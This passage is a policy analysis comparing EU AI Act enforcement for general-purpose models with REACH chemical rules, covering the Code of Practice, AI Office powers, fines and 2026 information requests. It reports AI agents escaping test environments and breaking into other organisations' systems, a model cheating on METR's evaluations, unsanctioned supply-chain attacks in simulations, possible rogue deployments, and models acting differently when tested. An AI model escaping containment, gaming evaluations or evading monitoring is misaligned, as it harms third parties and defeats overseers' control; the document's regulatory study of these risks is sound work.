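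A developer may also decide to stay out of Europe. Suppose an American company licenses its model to a software firm in Milan, which builds it into a product for European hospitals. The American company is normally the model's provider, even if it has no other European customers. But if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, the guidelines treat the Milan firm as the provider.

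The Milan firm is then in much the same position as a chemical importer whose supplier won't disclose what a product contains. It must document how someone else trained the model and, if the model has systemic risk, test its safety as well. A firm that has the parameters could run some of the tests, but it can't reconstruct the training records. Most firms would presumably choose another model. The exclusion therefore releases the foreign developer from its duties, and Europe either loses the product or gets it with poorer safety evidence.

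### The evidence every provider owes

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training.

The technical documentation contains most of the safety evidence. An annex to the Act requires it to cover at least the model's design and size, how the provider trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. It must also include the results of the provider's evaluations. But Article 53 doesn't require any particular evaluations, so a provider that ran few tests has few results to report. The documentation requirement mainly produces the second of the four results set out at the start, existing evidence.

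Providers draw up the documentation and keep it current so that they can give it to the AI Office on request, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. They don't file it anywhere. A provider that releases its model under an open-source licence and makes its parameters public doesn't have to prepare this documentation or the information for other businesses, unless the model has systemic risk.

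### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that bring systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. For most language models a standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold.

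Like tonnage under REACH, computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The AI Act applies its threshold more flexibly than REACH does. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that, as an exception, the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

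The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will. Because developers plan their training runs in advance, the notification may arrive months before release. It only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it contains little or nothing about safety.

Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. The duty to evaluate can produce new evidence, because a provider with no results must run tests to comply.

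Article 55 requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't specify any tests, and in 2026 experts still disagree about which protocols and tools qualify. AI providers therefore need to look elsewhere to find out what will satisfy the AI Office. REACH's annexes, by contrast, require specific tests, such as a 90-day study for a chemical company at 100 tonnes a year.

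A provider can show compliance in three ways. If the EU publishes an official technical standard for these duties, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Until then, the provider can rely on the Code of Practice or propose another adequate method for the Commission to assess. The European Union stated in its 2026 amendments that following the Code gives no such presumption, so the Commission could still find a signatory in breach.

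### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, on copyright, and on safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce risks across all such models. For each risk, the framework defines capability levels and the company's response when a model reaches them. The company must approve its first framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of approval. The company still sets its own thresholds, as Anthropic did when it changed its trigger for novel weapons, but the AI Office can see what they are and when they change.

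The framework must also say who in the company is responsible. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Naming people makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody was in charge.

Next the company identifies the risks. The Code requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Including loss of control matters because it brings in alignment tests, which the Act itself never mentions. The company must also look for other systemic risks specific to its model.

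The company then tests the model for each risk. The Code suggests methods such as question sets, practical tasks, attempts by experts to defeat the safeguards, and studies of whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help. Testers should try to bring out everything the model can do, so that a low score isn't the result of weak testing. During development, the company runs lighter tests at preset points, such as after a given amount of training. It must finish a full assessment before release, and it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error.

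Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this testing if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the whole process. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, provided it takes the extra uncertainty into account. The second exception may be hard to avoid while few organisations can do this work, but it lets the company decide who is qualified. Chemical testing has an official quality system for laboratories, but AI evaluators have nothing equivalent yet.

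The results go into a Model Report, the AI Act's closest equivalent to a registration dossier. It also describes the model, its expected uses and its safeguards, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. REACH registration requires something similar only for hazardous substances at ten tonnes or more.

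The Model Report must also contain at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A specialist at the AI Office can use these to see what the test looked like and whether the outputs seem like serious attempts at the task, but five examples out of several thousand are too few to show whether the overall score is right.

The company sends the report to the AI Office by the day of release. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later. It may leave out only what its home country's national security laws forbid it to share. After release, it updates the report whenever it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. This improves on REACH, where companies had never updated most dossiers. It also partly addresses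 the problem that a developer can change a model the week after filing its test results.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that hasn't read its own test transcripts, as Anthropic hadn't before July 2026, could therefore go months without noticing an incident and still meet the deadline.

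### Who signed

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and calls Meta the most prominent company that did not sign. Microsoft and IBM also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

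Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit, since Article 55 doesn't mention Model Reports or outside evaluators. Signing the Code is voluntary in the same sense as appointing an only representative. A company can refuse, but it must still meet the underlying duty, in this case under the Act, in a less convenient way. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail.

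### What reaches the AI Office and the public

| Evidence | Who owes it | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification of systemic risk | Providers of models with systemic risk | Within two weeks | The model's name on a Commission list |
| Technical documentation | All providers, with an exception for open-source models without systemic risk | On request | Nothing |
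| Summary of training content | All providers | On publication | The summary |
| Framework | Code signatories | Within five working days of approval | A shortened version, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Model Report | Code signatories | By release, with up to 15 working days' grace | A shortened version, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| Serious incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Nothing |

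Nearly all the safety evidence that the AI Office gets without asking comes through the Code of Practice. A company that has not signed the Code sends only a notification and any incident reports, and does not share its test results until the AI Office requests them.

The public learns much less under the AI Act than under REACH, because no rule in the Act makes test results public over a company's objection. The AI Office must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information, and signatories can shorten what they publish to protect commercial secrets or avoid weakening their safeguards. Secrecy is sometimes easier to justify here than for chemicals, because a detailed account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model could help someone repeat it, though it is harder to justify for the bare result of a test.

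### Powers to check the evidence

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They don't yet cover every model, because providers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but it can use three formal powers if those fail.

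Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation or any further information necessary to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines in its request. Representative Casar lacked this power when Anthropic declined to release its logs. But the request can only cover records relevant to the Act, and someone at the AI Office has to know enough to ask for them.

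Whistleblowers could help expose safety evidence that developers withhold. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models to report breaches, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). REACH might have worked better if toxicologists at foreign manufacturers had had a similar way to report unfavorable studies that their employers withheld. It is less clear how well the EU could protect an employee in California from retaliation.

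Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the Commission can require. This includes the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and can extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see what the testers are doing. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

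ECHA has no comparable power, and it seldom checks more than the paperwork. An authority that can run its own tests does not have to rely on the company's tests and scores, so this part of the Act is the most likely to show whether evidence is true and sufficient. Testing also requires skilled staff. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation to expand supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 people by 2030.

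Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The compliance provision does not mention Article 55, so it is unclear whether the Commission could use Article 93 to order a missing safety test, although it could fine the provider or run the test itself.

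The AI Office can't inspect a developer's premises outside the EU. Inside the EU, the 2026 amendments let it enter business premises and copy records, but only when it is supervising an AI system, such as a chatbot, that the provider has built on its own model. Inspectors in Dublin could find useful records about the model behind the chatbot, but the AI Office has to request any records held in San Francisco.

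### Fines

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, ignores a request for information, gives incorrect or misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. For a start-up with few sales, the €15 million limit could be a bigger threat than the 3% limit.

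Article 101 refers to the provider's own turnover. If the provider is a European subsidiary, the Commission will presumably want to count the whole group's turnover, and the courts may have to decide whether it can.

A provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended, and each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a normal limit of ten years. A developer can therefore be fined for a model it has already replaced, which removes one advantage of delay, but a fine imposed years later would not help people who had already used the model.

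### Selling without a registration

A chemical importer needs a registration number before it can bring in its first full tonne of the year, but an AI provider needs no approval before it puts a model on sale. Even a signatory that sends its Model Report on the morning of release doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to read it. The Commission can block a model as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, but it has to take the initiative.

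A completeness check does not ensure good evidence. Most of the high-tonnage dossiers in the German study had passed ECHA's check and still fell short. But the check does ensure that a file exists before the product is sold, and it makes the company bear the consequences of any delay. The AI Act has no such check, so a company outside the Code can begin selling with incomplete evidence, and the AI Office may not find out until it asks.

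After the sale, however, the Commission has more power than ECHA. It can test a model, fine the provider and have the model withdrawn, whereas ECHA can't take a substance off the market just because the data on it are inadequate.

| | REACH | AI Act, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound | EU manufacturers and importers, or a foreign manufacturer's only representative | The provider, wherever it is based |
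| Trigger | One tonne a year; more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes | Placing a model on the EU market; more duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Test standards | Listed tests, official methods and a laboratory quality system | "State of the art" evaluations; the Code suggests methods but fixes no list |
| Check before sale | Completeness check, then a registration number | None |
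| Who pays | Registrants share the cost of studies and pay ECHA a fee | Each provider pays for its own tests; no filing fee |
| Publication | Most study results and summaries | Summary of training content; under the Code, shortened frameworks and Model Reports where needed |
| Sanction | National penalties; ECHA can revoke a registration for an incomplete dossier but not for inadequate data | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall |

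## What the EU has obtained from AI developers so far

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask a developer for access to a model but couldn't require it. In May, the European Commission was in talks about two models that raised fears of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI volunteered access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier could report only "good exchanges" with Anthropic, according to a Reuters story carried by KFGO. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. European regulators depended on companies volunteering, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out.

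At the end of May, Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for information and access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Regnier had already warned that the Commission would secure access after August if it needed it, so the approaching date may have helped. Even with access, someone still has to test the model.

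Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before announcing them. Officials said on 31 July that more information was coming and that they might follow up formally. Anthropic could not have told the Commission much sooner, because it had only just found the incidents in its own transcripts.

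### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but the AI Office evidently expected companies to have already worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55.

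A company that ignores the first letter doesn't face an immediate fine. The Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered three subjects. The first was security, including how a developer stops people or an AI from stealing a model. The second was external evaluation, specifically how much access outside evaluators get and what the developer does with outside safety recommendations. The third was how developers monitor a model's use after release. The questions about evaluators address a weak point in the Code of Practice, its exception for companies that find no qualified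 outside tester.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia were contacted, but that figure covers all the requests together. If both accounts are right, most of these companies probably received no detailed questions about safety.

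Outsiders can measure compliance only for the training summaries, because companies must publish them. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI while the Commission could not yet enforce it. Many more providers had published by shortly after enforcement began, when *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. This suggests that about two-thirds of the models complied. The prospect of enforcement seems to have got companies to produce a document they had put off for a year. However, a training summary contains no safety test results, and writing one costs much less than running a dangerous-capability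 test.

### Whether any Chinese developer received a request

Nobody has publicly named a Chinese recipient. *More than 30 AI companies were covered* reports that the Commission kept its August list private and would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were on it. Virkkunen said that some providers got no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them over the previous months, so a company missing from the list may already have cooperated.

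The Commission's mention of Asia could refer to China, South Korea or Japan. Fortune (2026) named the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of the companies that new AI Office staff would monitor. This shows an intention to supervise DeepSeek, but not that anyone has written to it.

Chinese developers have stayed away from the EU's voluntary schemes. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), about 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by early August, but no Chinese model developer had. The only Chinese signatory the article mentions is the computer maker Lenovo. A company can ignore a voluntary code and still answer a formal request, so this is weak evidence about how DeepSeek or Alibaba would respond to one. They do have European business to lose. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products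 from design to disposal.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Over the summer, the two companies' AI agents escaped testing environments and entered other organisations' systems. These incidents became the first real test of the Commission's powers. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises press reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. News of the requests came out on 9 October, in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

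On the same day, Virkkunen met the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, for a special session on models escaping human control. According to the European Commission, the panel also discussed whether developers can still monitor their models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. Panel members then helped write questions for the two companies.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, lists what the AI Office asked:

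- every instance in which a model had breached containment
- whether any of them affected the EU
- what the company had changed as a result in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It describes the November questions as a request for additional information. The question about monitoring concerns more than the summer's incidents. If a developer can no longer follow what its models are doing, its count of past escapes may be too low.

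In a later case, the Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report after OpenAI agents took over a German website, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*. Regnier said officials had seen "many losses of control recently".

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission, which said in early December that it was assessing their answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not published the replies, and its statement doesn't make clear whether they cover all the November questions. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December, but might not decide until January. As of 6 December it had not announced any proceedings, and it stressed that it had "only sent requests for information".

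### Does the Act cover a model that nobody sold?

The incidents happened during testing, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act applied to them. Article 2 supports this view by excluding research and testing before release. So does the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, which leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Together, they suggest that a model that escapes from a test before release is not yet legally a general-purpose model. No provider would then have duties for it, and the AI Office would have no compliance to assess.

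Both exclusions end when the model goes on sale, so it matters which models were involved and when. If one of them was already available in Europe, the exclusions don't cover it. If the company released the model later, the Commission's guidelines expect documentation going back to the main pre-training run, which could cover the earlier tests. The hardest case is a model that the company never releases. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

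Andrš argues that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house. The Act's introductory recitals offer some support. According to one, the duties for models should not apply to a developer's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. That seems to imply that the duties can apply when the internal use is essential to a product. A developer that never sells a model but relies on it to write the code for its commercial chatbot is arguably using the model to provide a service.

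This argument has two weaknesses. A recital can help a court interpret the law but can't create a duty by itself. And a model that a company uses to develop its next model looks a lot like a model used for "research, development or prototyping", which the definition excludes.

Another argument relies on the company's existing duties instead of the escaped model. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk in Europe, so Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using such models. Stanciuc reports similar reasoning from Bloomberg's sources, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could reply that Article 55 covers only risks from models that meet the legal definition, and that an in-house research model does not. But if the company tests its commercial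 models in the same kind of environment, it can learn something about their risks from the research model's escape. An inquiry into whether it acted on that information would be easier to defend than one into the escape itself.

The Commission could also argue that the agents reached real computers, so this was testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion in Article 2 doesn't cover. This is probably the weakest of these arguments, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data, and nobody planned to gather data from Hugging Face's servers.

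Timing is also a problem, because the summer's incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking the duties on general-purpose models. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the companies could argue that the Commission can't punish what they did before it had that power. If that argument succeeded, the Commission could punish only failures that continued into August or came later.

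The Commission has not published a legal argument of its own. Virkkunen says the Commission is ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By sending the requests, the Commission has at least taken the position that it has the authority to make them. The companies answered, so no court has had to decide whether it does. Answering carried little legal risk, since a company can supply information and still deny that it broke the law.

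The dispute shows a general limit of importer-side rules, which rely on market access and so give the EU leverage only over companies that want European customers. REACH doesn't apply to a solvent that a factory in Ohio makes and uses on its own site, but few Europeans would be exposed to it. An AI agent running in an American data centre, however, can break into a computer in Germany even if its developer sells nothing in Europe. Some of the most serious risks come from models before they have any customers.

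### Staff and pace

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Fortune reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If the June total included none of them, the Office would have about 180 staff, though many do other work, such as promoting the use of AI.

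AIAL's count of published and missing summaries implies that at least 59 general-purpose models are on the EU market, not counting older models with a later deadline. Only some of the 59 pose systemic risk. Forty people can read that many companies' documents, but testing the models is harder. The scientific panel adds expertise, but its members have jobs elsewhere, mostly at universities. Christoph warned before the powers took effect that few outside evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The AI Office also has new duties under the 2026 amendments, including supervising chatbots that developers build on their own models.

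In an open letter, three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger powers, including testing models, removing them from the market and imposing fines. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask for enough staff and skills to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

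The second complaint seems stronger than the first. The Commission sent its requests within weeks and may open proceedings within about five months. That is much faster than the follow-up to ECHA's decisions under REACH, though reading replies faster doesn't make them more reliable. The pace is close to the Commission's under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, where it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules applying to the largest platforms. As Christoph notes, none of the early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year.

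### The record so far, by the four results

The EU has found someone answerable for each of the two companies it has publicly pursued, since both replied to formal requests. Mätzler's firm also represents providers of general-purpose models, so some foreign developers are appointing representatives. No one has published how many have done so, or checked these representatives the way chemical inspectors traced "only representatives" in 2014.

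AI developers have given the AI Office existing evidence in the form of incident reports, voluntary documents and two sets of replies. The briefings in July show that it would have received some of this without any powers. The replies presumably contain more than the voluntary documents, because the AI Office had already told the companies that the documents weren't enough. Since the replies are confidential, the public can't tell how much more the companies disclosed because of the legal threat.

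The question about every breach of containment is the most promising source of new evidence. Representative Casar asked Anthropic a similar question and did not get a full answer, but the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading reply. A company that has never searched its records for escapes must now search them or admit that it doesn't know, and the AI Office would learn something from either answer. It is not public whether OpenAI or Anthropic found new incidents this way.

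The Commission has not announced any use of its power to test a model itself, so for now it relies on what the companies tell it. It may be able to check some of their account of the known break-ins, because Hugging Face and the other victims have their own records. If an escape reached nobody else's computers, the developer may hold the only records.

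## Whether AI test results can be checked as chemical tests can

A disclosure rule can give the AI Office a developer's test results, but the Office's staff then have to decide how far to rely on tests they did not run. Chemicals regulators do this routinely. A toxicologist at ECHA can use a rat study from a laboratory in Ohio because the laboratory tested the substance that is on sale, followed a published method and works under government inspection, and because another laboratory repeating the study should get much the same result. This system sometimes fails, as with the mismatched materials that German reviewers found in REACH dossiers, but the reviewers could recognise these faults because they had a standard to compare the studies with.

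### A model is less fixed than a solvent

METR, the research organisation that reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had planned to have two newer models by October. Within months, test results for a frontier model may describe a product most customers no longer use.

A single release can come in several versions, and a test result for one doesn't automatically apply to the others. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards.

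Performance also depends on the software around a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the organisation ARC Prize, and 99% when a new adapter connected it to the test. Both figures come from ARC Prize, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra* by the technology company noze. OpenAI's launch page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the 99%. Both scores are accurate, but a regulator who saw only one would misjudge how much the adapter mattered.

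*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that models' output also changed with the interface and with access to web search. Evaluators often test a model through an API, whereas most people use it through an app. The paper warns that testing only one doesn't show whether safeguards work equally well in the other. It argues that draft US guidelines for automated benchmarks could miss this problem if they rely on API access and focus narrowly on accuracy.

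A low score may also partly reflect the limited computing power used in the test. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, lists as one of the field's weaknesses that evaluators test models with a fraction of the computing power the models get in real use. A model that fails a hacking task after an hour of computation might succeed after a day.

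Chemists deal with variation between samples by recording each sample's purity and composition. AI evaluators could likewise record the model version, instructions, tools, safeguards and computing budget. The AI Office would then know what the developer had tested, though it would still have to judge whether the result holds for other configurations that customers use.

### How much the scoring rules matter

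METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much a test result can depend on a single choice of method. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and Sol's estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports the highest and lowest of the three estimates, and R&D World reports the other.

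| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The model, the tasks and the evaluator were the same in all three rows, yet the top estimate is at least 24 times the bottom one. METR published all three and said none was a robust measurement. A developer reporting on its own model could submit only one, and the AI Office might not realise there were others.

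OpenAI made a choice of this kind when it tested Astra's capabilities. Astra sometimes refused dangerous tasks, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done them. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). This is the cautious option because it risks overstating a dangerous capability rather than missing one. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same behaviour. The Code of Practice largely leaves developers to make such decisions, set the thresholds and decide when to stop testing.

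Safety results from different developers are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) collected published results for ten models and found that the tests behind them used different prompts, judges, assumptions about the attacker and numbers of attempts. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. If each attempt to jailbreak a model has an independent 2% chance of working, ten attempts will succeed at least once 18% of the time, and 100 attempts 87% of the time. Two developers with equally safe models could therefore report very different results because one allowed more attempts. The paper also left out models with materially incomplete disclosure, so comparisons across the whole industry are probably even harder.

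A common reporting format would help, but it would not ensure that the testing was good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for collecting published results, warns that developers may present a high score for complete documentation as evidence of good testing. Similarly, companies could pass REACH's completeness check with inadequate data.

Developers' promises are easier to compare than their test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against the same 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A regulator can use such scores to see which company has committed to more, but not which company's model is safer.

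### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

AI developers' evaluation teams have no equivalent of the government inspectors who check chemical laboratories. Outside evaluators do some of the same work, but they generally need the developer's permission.

That permission has come with conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR negotiated better terms for a pilot study of AI agents that companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the published report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge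 or permission, but could not make one very hard to shut down.

The companies could still withdraw from the pilot without anyone announcing it, and they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR admits that it wanted to preserve its relationships with them. It challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to trust it. But unlike a laboratory inspector, it has to worry about whether the companies will invite it back.

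Access can also vary between releases. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examine Mythos 5.1 before release.

Government testers can have accidents too. The AI Security Institute has reported that an AI agent took unsanctioned actions during one of the institute's routine hacking tests, and has since changed its security. An inspection system would have to cover public laboratories as well as company ones.

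### When outsiders test the same model

Outside testers have sometimes supported a developer's account. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Irregular, an outside evaluator, then ran its own tests and reported them in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These results support OpenAI's concern but don't settle whether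 the capability was "critical". The two perfect scores may understate Astra's ability, because a test cannot measure improvement beyond 100%.

An outside evaluation of Astra's alignment was less favourable than OpenAI's own. OpenAI launched Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", Transformer reports, and OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks had produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. In late September, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, than earlier OpenAI models had.

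Both results could be correct, because the evaluators put the model in different situations. A chemical can likewise be harmless to the skin and toxic to the liver. But REACH requires companies to run a set list of tests, so they can't report on the skin alone. AI developers have no agreed list of the situations in which they must test alignment.

### Why tendencies are harder to establish than capabilities

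A capability test can give a fairly definite answer when the model succeeds, but not when it fails. For example, a model that breaks into a test server once has shown that it can. Alignment tests look for tendencies, such as deceiving users or exceeding instructions, so evaluators need to know how often a model does these things and in what circumstances.

Suppose evaluators run a model on n tasks and never see it misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour, p, that is reasonably consistent with this result at the usual 95% confidence level is given by:

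(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A model that misbehaves in none of 3,000 test runs could still misbehave as often as once in every 1,000 tasks. If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it could misbehave 1,000 times a day.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the test tasks are a random sample of what the model will do in use. The most worrying situations may be rare or new. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The written reasoning that could reveal this is becoming harder to monitor, which is one of the main concerns in Transformer's account of the Astra system card.

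### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help.

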